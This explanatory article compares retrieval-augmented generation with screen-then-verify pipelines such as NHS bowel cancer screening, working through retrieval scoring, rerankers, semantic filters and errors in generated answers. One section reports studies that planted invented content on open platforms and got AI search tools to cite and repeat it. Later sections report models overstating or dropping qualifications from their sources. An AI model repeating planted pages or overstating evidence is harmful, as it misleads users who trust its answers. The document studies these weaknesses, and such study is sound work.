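# How retrieval-augmented generation resembles a screen-then-verify pipeline, and where the comparison fails for written answers

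## What screening, verifying and retrieval-augmented generation are

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Without RAG, the model answers from its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without consulting a text. With RAG, a search component first finds a few passages relevant to the question in a collection of documents. The model then uses the question and those passages to write its answer.

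RAG roughly resembles a much older method, the screen-then-verify pipeline. The screen is a test that uses few resources, so it can run on every candidate in a large pool and discard most of them. The verifier, a more accurate test that uses more resources, then accepts or rejects each remaining candidate. RAG also starts with a fast pass over an enormous pool, and it ends with a computationally intensive model reading the few items that remain. The comparison is useful only as a way to explain RAG, and it fits some parts of RAG much better than others.

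### Bowel cancer screening as the everyday case

The National Health Service (NHS) in England posts a home test kit every two years to everyone aged 50 to 74. People send back a small stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it. If the amount exceeds a set threshold, the NHS invites the person for further tests, such as a colonoscopy, in which a clinician inspects the inside of the large bowel with a camera. *FIT and molecular tests versus colonoscopy* (Chang, Hao and Mao, 2026) puts the average American cost in 2021 at $57 for a kit and $2,571 for a colonoscopy.

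The UK National Screening Committee's *Wealth of evidence highlights the benefits of bowel cancer screening* (2025) reports that about 4.71 million people in England took the test in the year to March 2024. The programme invited 83,112 of them (1.76%) to further tests, which are the expensive stage, and found 5,320 cancers, about one for every 16 invitations.

The number of cancers the kit missed is harder to estimate, because the other 4.6 million people were not sent for a colonoscopy. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this partial verification and warn that it biases accuracy estimates unless the analyst corrects for it. Document search has the same problem, because nobody reads the millions of passages that a search does not retrieve.

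A programme can loosen its screen to find more cases, but more people then need the follow-up test. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that the threshold would fall from 120 to 80 micrograms of blood per gram of stool. The agency expects the change to find about 600 more cancers early each year, a rise of around 11%, and to require 35% more colonoscopies. Clinics will need time to recruit staff, and the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) describes a phased introduction lasting until March 2028.

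### The arithmetic of two stages

Two measures describe how well a stage works. Recall is the share of the relevant items in the pool that the stage keeps; medicine calls it sensitivity. Precision is the share of the items the stage keeps that are relevant. For the pipeline as a whole:

final recall = recall of the screen × recall of the verifier on the items that passed the screen

An item that the screen drops never reaches the verifier, so the verifier cannot rescue it, however accurate it is.

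The formula is often shortened to the product of the two tests' separately measured sensitivities, as in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases. This is correct if the two tests make their mistakes independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that this assumption is common in the medical literature, partly because manufacturers do not usually report how one test's results depend on another's. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to miss the same cases, the second is more sensitive among items that passed the first than among those that failed it.

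A small data set in the review by Fanshawe and colleagues shows the difference. Patients in Oxford with bowel symptoms took the stool test twice, and ten of them turned out to have cancer. The first test detected nine of the cancers, and the second detected eight, all among those nine. The second test's recall was therefore 80% across all ten patients, but 89% (eight of nine) among those who had already tested positive. A rule that required two positives would have found eight of the ten cancers, or 80%, whereas multiplying the two tests' overall recalls, 90% and 80%, would have predicted 72%. Ten patients are far too few to estimate anything about the test, but the example shows that the formula needs the second test's recall among patients who tested positive on the first.

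In an invented example closer to document search, a pool of 1,000,000 items holds 20 relevant ones. The screen passes 200 items, 18 of them relevant, so its recall is 90% and its precision only 9%. The verifier accepts 95% of the relevant items and 2% of the irrelevant ones that reach it. On average it keeps 0.95 × 18 = 17.1 relevant items and 0.02 × 182 = 3.6 irrelevant ones. The table compares this with a looser screen, which passes 1,000 items, 19 of them relevant, and with a verifier that checks the whole pool.

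| Arrangement | Costly checks | Right items kept | Wrong items kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen passes 200 (18 relevant) | 200 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 86% | 82% |
| Screen passes 1,000 (19 relevant) | 1,000 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 90% | 48% |
| No screen | 1,000,000 | 19.0 | about 20,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The last row shows that a screen does more than save money. A verifier that wrongly accepts one irrelevant item in fifty works well on 200 candidates but is useless on a million, where it would accept about 20,000 irrelevant items along with the 19 relevant ones. The row somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of the pool would be obviously irrelevant, and a real verifier would make fewer mistakes there than among the look-alikes that pass the screen. But to match the first row's precision, it could make only about four mistakes in the entire pool. In the first row, even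 a flawless verifier would leave recall at 90%, because the screen has already removed two relevant items.

All this assumes that the verifier runs on everything the screen passes. In Australia's bowel programme, the statistics agency AIHW has follow-up assessments on record for only 85.4% of people with a positive test. That share is a third factor in the product, and it is easy to leave out. Chang and colleagues, who all work for diagnostics companies, modelled screening 9.2 million Americans with either a kit or a colonoscopy. They credit the kit with 44,132 cancers and about 300,000 colonoscopies, compared with 56,810 cancers and 9.2 million colonoscopies if everyone has a colonoscopy. But 44,132 is the number of cancers that the kit flags. The same model assumes that 80% of people with a positive kit result go on to a colonoscopy, and that a colonoscopy catches 95% of cancers, so only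 about 33,500 of the flagged cancers would be confirmed.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that with parametric memory, the knowledge stored in a model's weights, it is hard to revise or extend what the model knows or see where an answer came from. So they added a second memory of ordinary text, which people can read and edit.

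Retrieval-augmented generation starts with an index, which is built before anyone asks a question. To build theirs, Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a query arrives, a second network turns it into the same kind of vector. The retriever, the component that quickly scores the pool and returns a shortlist, then finds the passages whose vectors best match the query's. In training it returned the top five or ten, at most one passage in two million, so it was a far stricter screen than the NHS stool test, which passes on about one person in 57.

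Next comes the writing. The generator, the language model that produces the answer, was a model of 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by present standards. It read the question joined to one passage at a time, and the system combined the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The system scores each possible answer by summing over the shortlisted passages. For each passage, it multiplies the probability that the generator assigns to the answer given that passage by the retriever's score for the passage. A second version repeats the weighting at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Both versions give a poorly matched passage less weight, and neither has a step that accepts or rejects passages.

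On a standard set of factual questions, the system gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval in the comparison, which had 11 billion parameters, did so 36.6% of the time. The system's text memory was also easy to replace. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each post. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other.

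The 2020 design lacks two steps, reranking and citing, that engineers now usually include when they describe the sequence. Reranking comes between retrieval and writing. A slower model, called a reranker, reads the question together with each shortlisted passage and reorders the shortlist. An earlier system with a reranker had scored 41.5% on the same questions, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that the best results of the time did not require one. Many later systems still include one. The 2020 system also returned text without citations, whereas current products attach links to the pages that are meant to support the answer. The combining step has changed too, and systems now usually put all the chosen passages into the model's input at once.

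### Search engines, document assistants and agents

The most visible use of RAG is in web search. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a September 2025 seminar of 39 researchers, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues contrast the traditional list of "ten blue links" with generated text that includes references. The first public prototypes to generate such text were You.com's You Chat and the now defunct Neeva AI, followed by Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Perplexity and Baidu's Ernie. When the researchers were asked before the seminar whether RAG would replace ranked search for end users, 16 said no and 13 said yes.

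Google tells website owners that its generative search features use RAG, which it also calls grounding. Its ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages from the search index, and the model uses them to write a response with clickable links. The features also use what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models keep identifying supporting pages while they generate the response, so "retrieve, then write, then cite" is a simplification for at least this system.

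Document assistants apply the same steps to a private pool, such as a firm's contracts or a hospital's guidelines. Agents repeat the steps. The model searches, reads the results, identifies what is still missing and searches again, perhaps dozens of times, before it writes anything for the user.

Running several searches can raise the screen's recall, because a passage survives if any query finds it. Two screens that each have 90% recall and miss items independently have a combined recall of 99%. If their misses are moderately correlated, Fanshawe and colleagues' calculation for a repeated stool test gives 94.5%. The repeat did even worse in the Oxford patients, where it missed the one cancer that the first test had missed and wrongly flagged 48 more people out of 1,299. Rewordings of a single question probably behave more like a repeated stool test than like independent tests, so an agent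 gains most when its later searches look for something different from the first.

### Four candidates for the verifier

In the bowel programme, it is obvious which stage does the verifying. It was nearly as clear in search with a list of links, where the engine screened pages and the user opened a few and judged them. Hagen and colleagues describe the attraction of RAG as a reduction in the effort of extracting information from individual results. But much of that effort was verification, and if the user no longer does it, either some component of the system does or it goes undone.

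Like a verifier, the reranker uses more computation per item than the retriever and processes only what the retriever returns. But it ranks passages and, unless the designer adds a cut-off, rejects none of them. If it receives ten useless passages, it still ranks one of them first. A semantic filter, which returns every document that meets a condition stated in ordinary language, does make yes-or-no decisions. The reranker also runs before the answer is written, so it cannot check the answer.

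The generator is usually the most expensive model in the chain, and it reads every passage that reaches it. It may well ignore a bad passage, but it writes new text and can do so without any good passage. A colonoscopy, by contrast, can find cancer only in patients who come in for one. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. Those extra correct answers are useful to people using a search engine.

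An automatic checker runs after the answer is written. It takes a claim, which is one checkable statement in the answer, and judges whether the evidence supports it. This does verify the claim, but the claim was never in the pool and was never screened.

The last candidate is the user, who can check the answer against the cited pages. This is closest to how search worked before, and it gives the user back the work that RAG was supposed to remove. It also depends on users making the effort, much as the Australian programme depends on people attending their follow-up. Which of the four candidates, if any, verifies a written answer the way a colonoscopy verifies a positive result from a screening kit?

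## How retrieval screens documents, and what a true verifier adds

Any verifier in a RAG system depends on the documents that the retrieval stages pass on. Large search systems often apply three scoring methods in sequence. Each is usually more accurate than the one before, but so much slower that it can run only on the documents the previous method kept.

Hao and Wang (2026), in *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval*, describe a system that takes questions in English and searches English machine translations of about ten million news articles written in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Keyword scoring cuts the ten million to 2,000, embeddings rank those and keep 1,000, and a reranker reorders the top 20.

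### Keywords, embeddings and rerankers

The standard keyword score is BM25. It adds up one term for each word of the question:

score = Σ weight(word) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

weight(word) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and A is the average document length in the pool. N is the number of documents in the pool, and n is the number that contain the word. The setting k controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (Huo, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses the common values k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

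Rare words count the most. In a pool of a million documents, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of 6.9, while a word that occurs in 990,000 has a weight of 0.01. Each repetition of a word within a document adds less than the last. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two by 1.375 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. In a document twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by only 0.71.

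BM25 takes little compute per question because the search engine has already built, for each word, a list of the documents that contain it. The engine then does a little arithmetic only for documents on the lists for the question's words. But a page about "colonoscopy" scores zero for the question "camera test for the bowel" unless it also uses words from the question.

Embedding vectors can match a question to text that shares no words with it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Hao and Wang used vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Comparing one question with ten million such vectors would take about ten billion multiplications, even though the document vectors are also computed in advance. They avoided this by computing similarities only for the 2,000 articles that BM25 had kept.

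Systems that use embeddings to search the whole pool generally rely on approximate nearest-neighbour search. In one common design, the index links each vector to some of its close neighbours. The search starts at one vector, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current vector. This measures only a small fraction of the distances, but it can stop too early and miss a document that a full comparison would have found, so the index is itself a screen with imperfect recall.

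Most rerankers are cross-encoders. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) explains that these process the question and the document together instead of separately. This helps with a question such as "which drugs raise blood pressure?" A page about drugs for raised blood pressure has almost the same words and topic, but a model that reads both texts together has a better chance of detecting that the page doesn't answer the question. Hao and Wang asked a four-billion-parameter model whether each article was relevant, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as the article's score.

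A cross-encoder can't do any of this work in advance because it needs the question. *Glance* (2026), which uses the generator as a reranker, reports scoring 100 passages in 1.05 seconds on an Nvidia B200 chip. At that rate, scoring ten million articles for a single question would take about 29 hours.

The early stages, which use little compute, have a large effect on the final result. On Hao and Wang's development questions, the first 1,000 results from BM25 contained 59% of the articles known to be relevant. The version of the pipeline that ranked articles best before the reranker reached 63%, so more than a third of the relevant articles were missing before the reranker began.

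### Relevance is not truth or sufficiency

All three scores measure how well a document matches a question. For a question about the threshold of the English bowel test, a good retriever should return pages that give 120 micrograms and pages that give 80, because both are relevant. While the NHS phases in the change, the correct figure depends on the date and possibly the place. BM25 and cosine similarity don't check either figure, and Hao and Wang asked their reranker only about relevance.

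A relevant passage may also not be enough to answer the question. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) tests retrieval on questions whose answers a reader has to infer from the passage. Five rerankers improved only marginally on the retrievers alone, and further training on the task made the best reranker worse. The passages that best support an inference are apparently not always the ones that most resemble the question.

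*Every Clause Counts* (2026) also finds that most rerankers barely react to conditions on the kind of document wanted, such as its source, format or intended audience. On a scale of instruction-following, OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, scored 63.0 for conditions on keywords but only 7.4 for conditions on audience. The paper's own reranker, which checks these properties directly, scored 52.1 on audience. The weakness therefore comes largely from what designers ask the reranker to judge. If they don't think to include a property such as source, a user who wants "official guidance" may get a blog post on the same subject.

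### The limits of a single vector

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that a vector of fixed length can serve only a limited variety of questions. Suppose a pool has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there is a question that should return exactly that set. Suppose also that each document in the set must outscore each document outside it by at least 2γ, a safety margin against noise. If the vectors have d numbers, or dimensions, then:

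C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is a packing argument. Two questions that call for different sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, each time by the full margin, so their vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such questions.

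With a margin of γ = 0.1 and a pool of a million documents, the vectors need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair of documents, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Weller and colleagues note that most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions and that the largest research models use about 4,096.

These are minimum requirements, and practical ones are higher. In a second experiment, Weller and colleagues used no text and had an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, using the correct answers. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could be enough to retrieve any pair of documents from about four million, and 4,096 dimensions any pair from about 250 million. A real embedding model has to derive its vectors from text, without access to the answers.

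They then built LIMIT, a data set that people find trivially easy. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a made-up person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Two documents answer each question, and the answers cover nearly every possible pair of 46 documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100, while BM25 was close to perfect.

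In a version with only the 46 documents, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and one leading embedding model's score fell by 39%.

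The theorem explains only part of this failure. Freely placed vectors solve the 46-document version with 12 dimensions, so the models tested, which had between 1,024 and 4,096, had more than enough dimensions but did not use them well. Training on similar questions barely helped. The theorem also assumes that someone might ask for any combination of documents, whereas real users want a tiny fraction of those combinations, and Weller and colleagues cannot predict which ones will fail. In practice, keyword scoring and embeddings miss different documents, so a system that uses both has better recall than either alone.

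### When a longer shortlist makes the result worse

If the screen drops relevant documents, passing more documents to the reranker may recover them. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this works by having rerankers score ever larger parts of the pool. According to its abstract, the best rerankers of the time brought diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point they made the results worse. They frequently gave high scores to documents that had nothing in common with the question.

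This can happen because false positives increase with the number of candidates. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) describe a typical search agent setup in which a reranker orders up to 50 candidates and the agent receives the top five. Suppose a reranker gives a very high score to one in every 200 irrelevant documents. It will usually make no such mistake among 20 candidates, but it will make about five among 1,000, enough to fill all five places.

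Huo and colleagues looked for the best reranking depth for each question. They reranked up to 1,000 passages for each of 1,000 questions put to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and had a language model grade the results. Reranking more passages improved the results for some questions. For others, such as a request for the phone number of the Massachusetts attorney general, it did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Choosing the best depth for each question would have improved the results by more than 7% while reranking only a fifth as many passages. Some of that gain comes from hindsight, because a depth picked as the best after the scores are known can never score worse than a fixed one.

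More recent evidence is mixed and seems to depend on the reranker. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) finds that the gains level off or reverse after 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another, possibly because its reranker reads all the documents in one long input. But in *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), a Google reasoning model kept improving up to 100 candidates, the most tested, and ranked about 20% better with 100 than with ten. In *Glance*, both the new reranker and an ordinary cross-encoder did better with 200 passages than with 100, although the new reranker's time per question rose from about one second to nearly 16.

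A modern reranker can probably handle about a hundred candidates without harm. None of these results supports running one on a whole pool, even if computing power were no obstacle.

### Pages written to be selected

Publishers can adapt their pages to a retriever, whereas bowel cancers do not adapt to the stool test. An industry called generative engine optimisation now adapts pages for paying clients, promising them more mentions in AI-written answers.

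Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how easily public posts can get cited by AI search tools. They first recorded which websites ten of these tools cited most often. Many were sites where anyone can publish. Of 22 such platforms they tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. In April 2026 they invented a concept that did not appear anywhere on the web and posted articles about it on nine platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and Grok, had cited the articles.

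Liu and colleagues also planted distinctive phrases and figures in the articles to make them recognisable in later answers. After a tool first cited the articles, it cited them in 63% of its later answers on the invented concept and repeated planted material in 32%, on average across the eight tools. The averages were 36% and 4.7% for an invented product, and 19% and 3.5% for a contested matter of opinion on which the web already had plenty of material.

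An invented concept is the easiest target because the planted pages are the only ones on the subject. They are perfectly relevant, so any retriever that works properly will return them. The count of repeated phrases also does not show whether an answer endorsed the material or warned against it. The weaker results for opinions suggest that a well-covered topic offers some protection. The experiment does establish that, for a new or obscure term, passing the screen is almost no evidence that a page is true.

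The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In a separate test, articles on a self-hosted blog were still uncited after a week, even when there were 40. In another test, Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one AI search tool cited the planted content within an hour.

Commercial operations already do this on a larger scale. *GEOHunter* (2026) identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms that belonged to one network promoting ordinary consumer goods and services. All nine assistants in the study cited the network's articles, which made up 4.5% to 20% of the pages cited, depending on how strictly the study attributed pages to the network.

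In the two-stage arithmetic, the share of bad items that pass the screen therefore rises as publishers learn what the screen selects for. A verifier that applied a different test, such as whether independent sources confirm the page, could catch some of these pages, while a reranker that scores relevance a second time will probably pass them.

### Semantic filters, where a model does verify

In a semantic filter, a language model does judge whether documents screened by a cheaper model meet a condition, such as "this court opinion reverses a lower court's ruling". Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering*, define the task as a yes-or-no judgment on each document by an expensive language model.

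The simplest method is to run the slow model on every document. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) reports that this takes thousands of seconds per condition for a collection of 10,000 documents. Most systems therefore start with a faster model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1. They reject documents that score below a lower threshold, accept those that score above an upper one, and run the slow model only on those in between.

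Unlike NHS bowel screening, which does not diagnose cancer from the stool test alone, a semantic filter accepts clear cases based only on the cheap model's output. If the upper threshold were so high that no document reached it, the filter would become an ordinary screen-then-verify pipeline, with an expensive check on every accepted document.

The overall accuracy follows from two numbers. If G is the share of documents that the cheap model settles, and Q is the share of those on which it agrees with the expensive model, then:

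accuracy = 1 − G × (1 − Q)

With G = 0.80 and Q = 0.95, accuracy is 0.96. In a collection of 10,000 documents, the cheap model settles 8,000 and disagrees with the expensive model on 400 of them. The expensive model judges the other 2,000, so the total remains 400 disagreements in 10,000.

Q isn't known in advance, so the system estimates it by running the expensive model on a sample of the documents and comparing the two models' judgments. It then sets the thresholds to meet the user's accuracy target, such as 95%, with an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 5%. Unlike the previous section's pipelines, a semantic filter can guarantee, before anyone inspects the output, that it will reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

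### How well four filters keep their promises

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this promise in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* by benchmarking four systems. LOTUS and BARGAIN both use a small language model as the cheap scorer but set their thresholds differently. ScaleDoc trains a very small neural network for each new condition, using document embeddings and some of the expensive model's judgments. Task Cascade has an AI agent devise a series of easier questions, which cheaper models answer from parts of each document.

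BARGAIN sets thresholds most cautiously. It places a series of imaginary bets against Q being no higher than the target, and accepts a proposed threshold only if the bets multiply the starting stake by 20. If Q really is that low, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. LOTUS relies on a standard approximation that works best with large samples, while Task Cascade uses the agreement rate in its sample with no safety margin.

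The benchmark has ten workloads and 254,369 documents in all. Each workload pairs a collection of documents with one condition, such as whether a contract contains a promise not to sue over intellectual property, whether a film's protagonist makes a critical decision based on false information, or whether a game review is positive. The documents range from single sentences to screenplays of about 23,000 words. Hou and colleagues set a target of 95% accuracy with a 5% risk of missing it, and ran three of the systems 100 times on each workload. They ran Task Cascade only once on each because a single run took between 1.6 and 40 hours.

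In the table, the first figure in each cell is for a pair of Qwen models and the second is for a pair of Gemma models.

| System | Documents spared the expensive model | Average accuracy | Runs that met the 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83% / 79% | 97.1% / 97.0% | 982 / 971 of 1,000 |
| BARGAIN | 49% / 54% | 98.6% / 98.8% | 988 / 990 of 1,000 |
| ScaleDoc | 51% / 51% | 96.0% / 95.5% | 850 / 794 of 1,000 |
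| Task Cascade | 79% / 65% | 95.5% / 95.2% | 8 / 5 of 10 |

The totals make LOTUS look somewhat more reliable than it was on the contracts, where its failures were concentrated. There it met the target in 87 of 100 runs with the Qwen models and 76 with the Gemma models, well short of the promised 95. The collection has 489 documents, and the benchmark used 10% of each collection for calibration, so LOTUS set its thresholds from about 49 judgments. An approximation meant for large samples is most likely to fail on a small sample of long, difficult documents. BARGAIN met the target in at least 97 of 100 runs on every workload.

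BARGAIN achieved this reliability by using the expensive model more. To see how much of that use was necessary, Hou and colleagues also ran the expensive model on every document and calculated, with hindsight, the largest share of documents that each cheap scorer could have settled while still meeting the target. This share differed by less than two percentage points between LOTUS and BARGAIN on every workload. Yet with the Qwen models, the share that LOTUS actually settled without the expensive model was at least ten points higher than BARGAIN's on all ten workloads. The difference was largest on the contracts, at 82% against 11%, though some of LOTUS's savings there came from runs that missed the target.

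The accuracy formula helps explain the gap. BARGAIN requires Q itself to reach the 95% target, which is stricter than necessary. If the cheap model settles half the documents, a Q of 90% already gives an overall accuracy of 95%. Hou and colleagues also suggest that the cheap model might have settled more documents with uneven thresholds. The version they tested places its two thresholds symmetrically, partly because they had to adapt BARGAIN to the two-threshold format.

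Setting thresholds well can also improve results from a weaker scorer. When Hou and colleagues used the LOTUS method to set thresholds for the ScaleDoc scorer, the share of runs that met the target with the Qwen models rose from 85% to 96%, and overall savings did not fall. But thresholds don't explain every shortfall. In seven combinations of system and workload, even the best thresholds would have settled fewer than half the documents.

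Sending fewer documents to the expensive model does not cut costs proportionally, because the small model still has to process every document. The small Qwen model costs $0.08 per million input tokens and the large one $0.29, so running the small model on everything costs about 28% of the input cost of running the large one on everything. If the filter then sends 20% of the documents to the large model, the total rises to about 48%, excluding the calibration sample. Task Cascade cost between 2.9 and 12.3 times as much as running the expensive model on every document.

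Newer designs avoid some of this waste. Kim and colleagues add a safety margin only where the sample is too small to be informative, and switch methods according to how difficult the condition is. At a 90% target, their filter was 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier method and met the target for 95% of conditions. They estimate that an ideal filter could be 4 to 20 times as fast as theirs.

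### Agreement with the expensive model is not truth

Throughout this research, "accuracy" means agreement with the compute-intensive model. Kim and colleagues state that they treat its judgments as the truth, and describe this as the standard convention. This is a reasonable way to test whether a shortcut reproduces the full computation's results, but it doesn't show whether those results are correct.

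The benchmark contains evidence that it often was not. Hou and colleagues used two expensive models, one from each family. The Gemma model labeled 47% of the contracts as meeting the condition, and the Qwen model 19%, so they disagreed on at least 28% of the contracts. Because the question is yes-or-no, one model is wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them mislabeled 14% or more of the contracts. A filter could match that model's labels 95% of the time and still give a lawyer a poor list.

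Overall accuracy can also hide low recall when few documents meet the condition. One workload asks which emails from the energy company Enron came from a senior employee, and the Gemma model labeled 6.5% of them as matches. A filter that rejected every email would be 93.5% accurate and find nothing. One that met the 95% target could still miss about three-quarters of the senior employees' emails. Task Cascade, which let the cheaper models decide nearly every email, reached 94.2%, barely better than rejecting them all. LOTUS and BARGAIN can be set to guarantee recall instead, which is better when missing a document matters more than wrongly including one.

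### Four conditions for a guarantee

Even with these reservations, a semantic filter, unlike the other retrieval systems in this section, gives each document a verdict and limits how often the low-compute verdicts differ from the high-compute ones. Four features of the task make this possible.

1. Each item gets its own judgment. The verdict on one contract does not depend on which other contracts are in the collection, so the filter can divide the work between two models and add up their errors.
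2. The output is a subset of the input. The filter can wrongly keep a document or wrongly drop one, but it cannot return a document that was never in the collection. Those are the only two errors to count.
3. Each item has a fixed label. For a given condition and a given expensive model, there is one yes or no to compare with the cheap model's verdict. In practice this holds only approximately, since language models can give different answers to the same input.
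4. A sample reveals the error rate. The filter can run the expensive model on some documents and apply the result to the rest, provided that the sample represents them. Hou and colleagues warn that the guarantee may lapse when new documents join the collection.

The retrieval half of RAG could meet the first three conditions. A reranker like the one Hao and Wang used already scores each article separately, and a cut-off would turn its scores into verdicts. Calibration is harder because relevant documents are rare. In the benchmark's workloads, between 6.5% and 85% of documents met the condition, so even a small sample contained examples of both kinds. But in a pool of a million passages with 20 relevant ones, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.2 relevant passages on average, too few to estimate what the screen had missed.

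*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2025) offers a partial solution. It uses past questions with known relevant documents to set one threshold for the retriever and another for the ranking stage, to keep the average error at each stage below a chosen level. But the guarantee covers only documents on the candidate list that comes with each question. It also covers only relevance, so a page written to be selected could pass both stages without violating the guarantee.

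## What changes when the model writes an answer

The generator does not fully meet any of the four conditions that a semantic filter's guarantee depends on: the judgments are separate, the output is drawn from the input, the labels are fixed, and the error rate can be estimated from a sample.

### New sentences and missing ones

Unlike a filter, a generator writes new sentences, and a sentence can be wrong even when every passage behind it is right. Suppose someone asks whether a certain migraine drug works, and the retriever returns three accurate passages (the drug is invented):

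- Passage A: in a three-month trial in adults, the drug reduced migraine attacks by 40%.
- Passage B: regulators have approved the drug for patients aged 12 and over.
- Passage C: when researchers followed up the same adults after a year, the benefit had disappeared.

For example, a model might answer that a drug reduces migraine attacks by 40% in patients aged 12 and over. Passage A supports the 40%, but only for adults. Passage B supports the age range but gives no effect size. Together they still don't support the answer, because the trial that found the 40% reduction included no teenagers. Even a perfect verifier would accept every passage and miss the error, because it arises when the model combines them.

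The answer also leaves out passage C, which is harder to notice. A reader who compares the sentence with passages A and B can spot the mismatch between adults and 12-year-olds, but nothing in the answer points to the follow-up. If the model had written "in adults", the sentence would have matched its source and still misled someone considering taking the drug for years.

Checking the claims in an answer measures its precision. Omissions lower its recall, and to measure recall the reader needs to know what the answer should have contained. The reader must then read all the passages and, if the retriever missed something, search the pool again. The bowel programme has the same problem with missed cases among people whose kits came back negative.

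Methods for detecting omissions therefore start from the source. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The system learns from clinicians' summaries which sentences in a patient's record most deserve inclusion, then lists those that the AI summary does not cover. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on Korean court work, includes a summary that correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal, which was essential to the ruling. One of the models accepted the summary. A lawyer without access to the judgment would also have had little reason to doubt it.

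Errors of combination also occur in real outputs. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original annotations of a standard collection of RAG outputs with a refined set that marks 3,540 more stretches of unsupported text. About 39% of these generalise beyond the evidence, 25% get numbers or logic wrong, and 18% present an inference as a fact. In one example, the source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 of them passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Because the first annotators missed all of these errors, the percentages probably overstate how common subtle mistakes are among errors in general. But *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) finds that several leading research agents frequently draw simpler conclusions than their cited evidence supports.

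### Claims from memory

The generator can also draw claims from its parametric memory, and no retriever has screened those claims. They are sometimes right, as in the 2020 system that Lewis and colleagues built, but a model can also fill a gap with something outdated or false.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot with three-part questions on subjects such as British visas and university admission. The reference material often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, so most of the gap-filling was default behavior that an instruction could change.

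The instruction was less effective against overstatement. For an English test, the material read "most programmes require 6.5", but a model answered that the required score was 6.5. With Claude Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added or strengthened claim. When a stronger model judged the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the example shows that a model can drop a qualification while appearing to stay within its sources.

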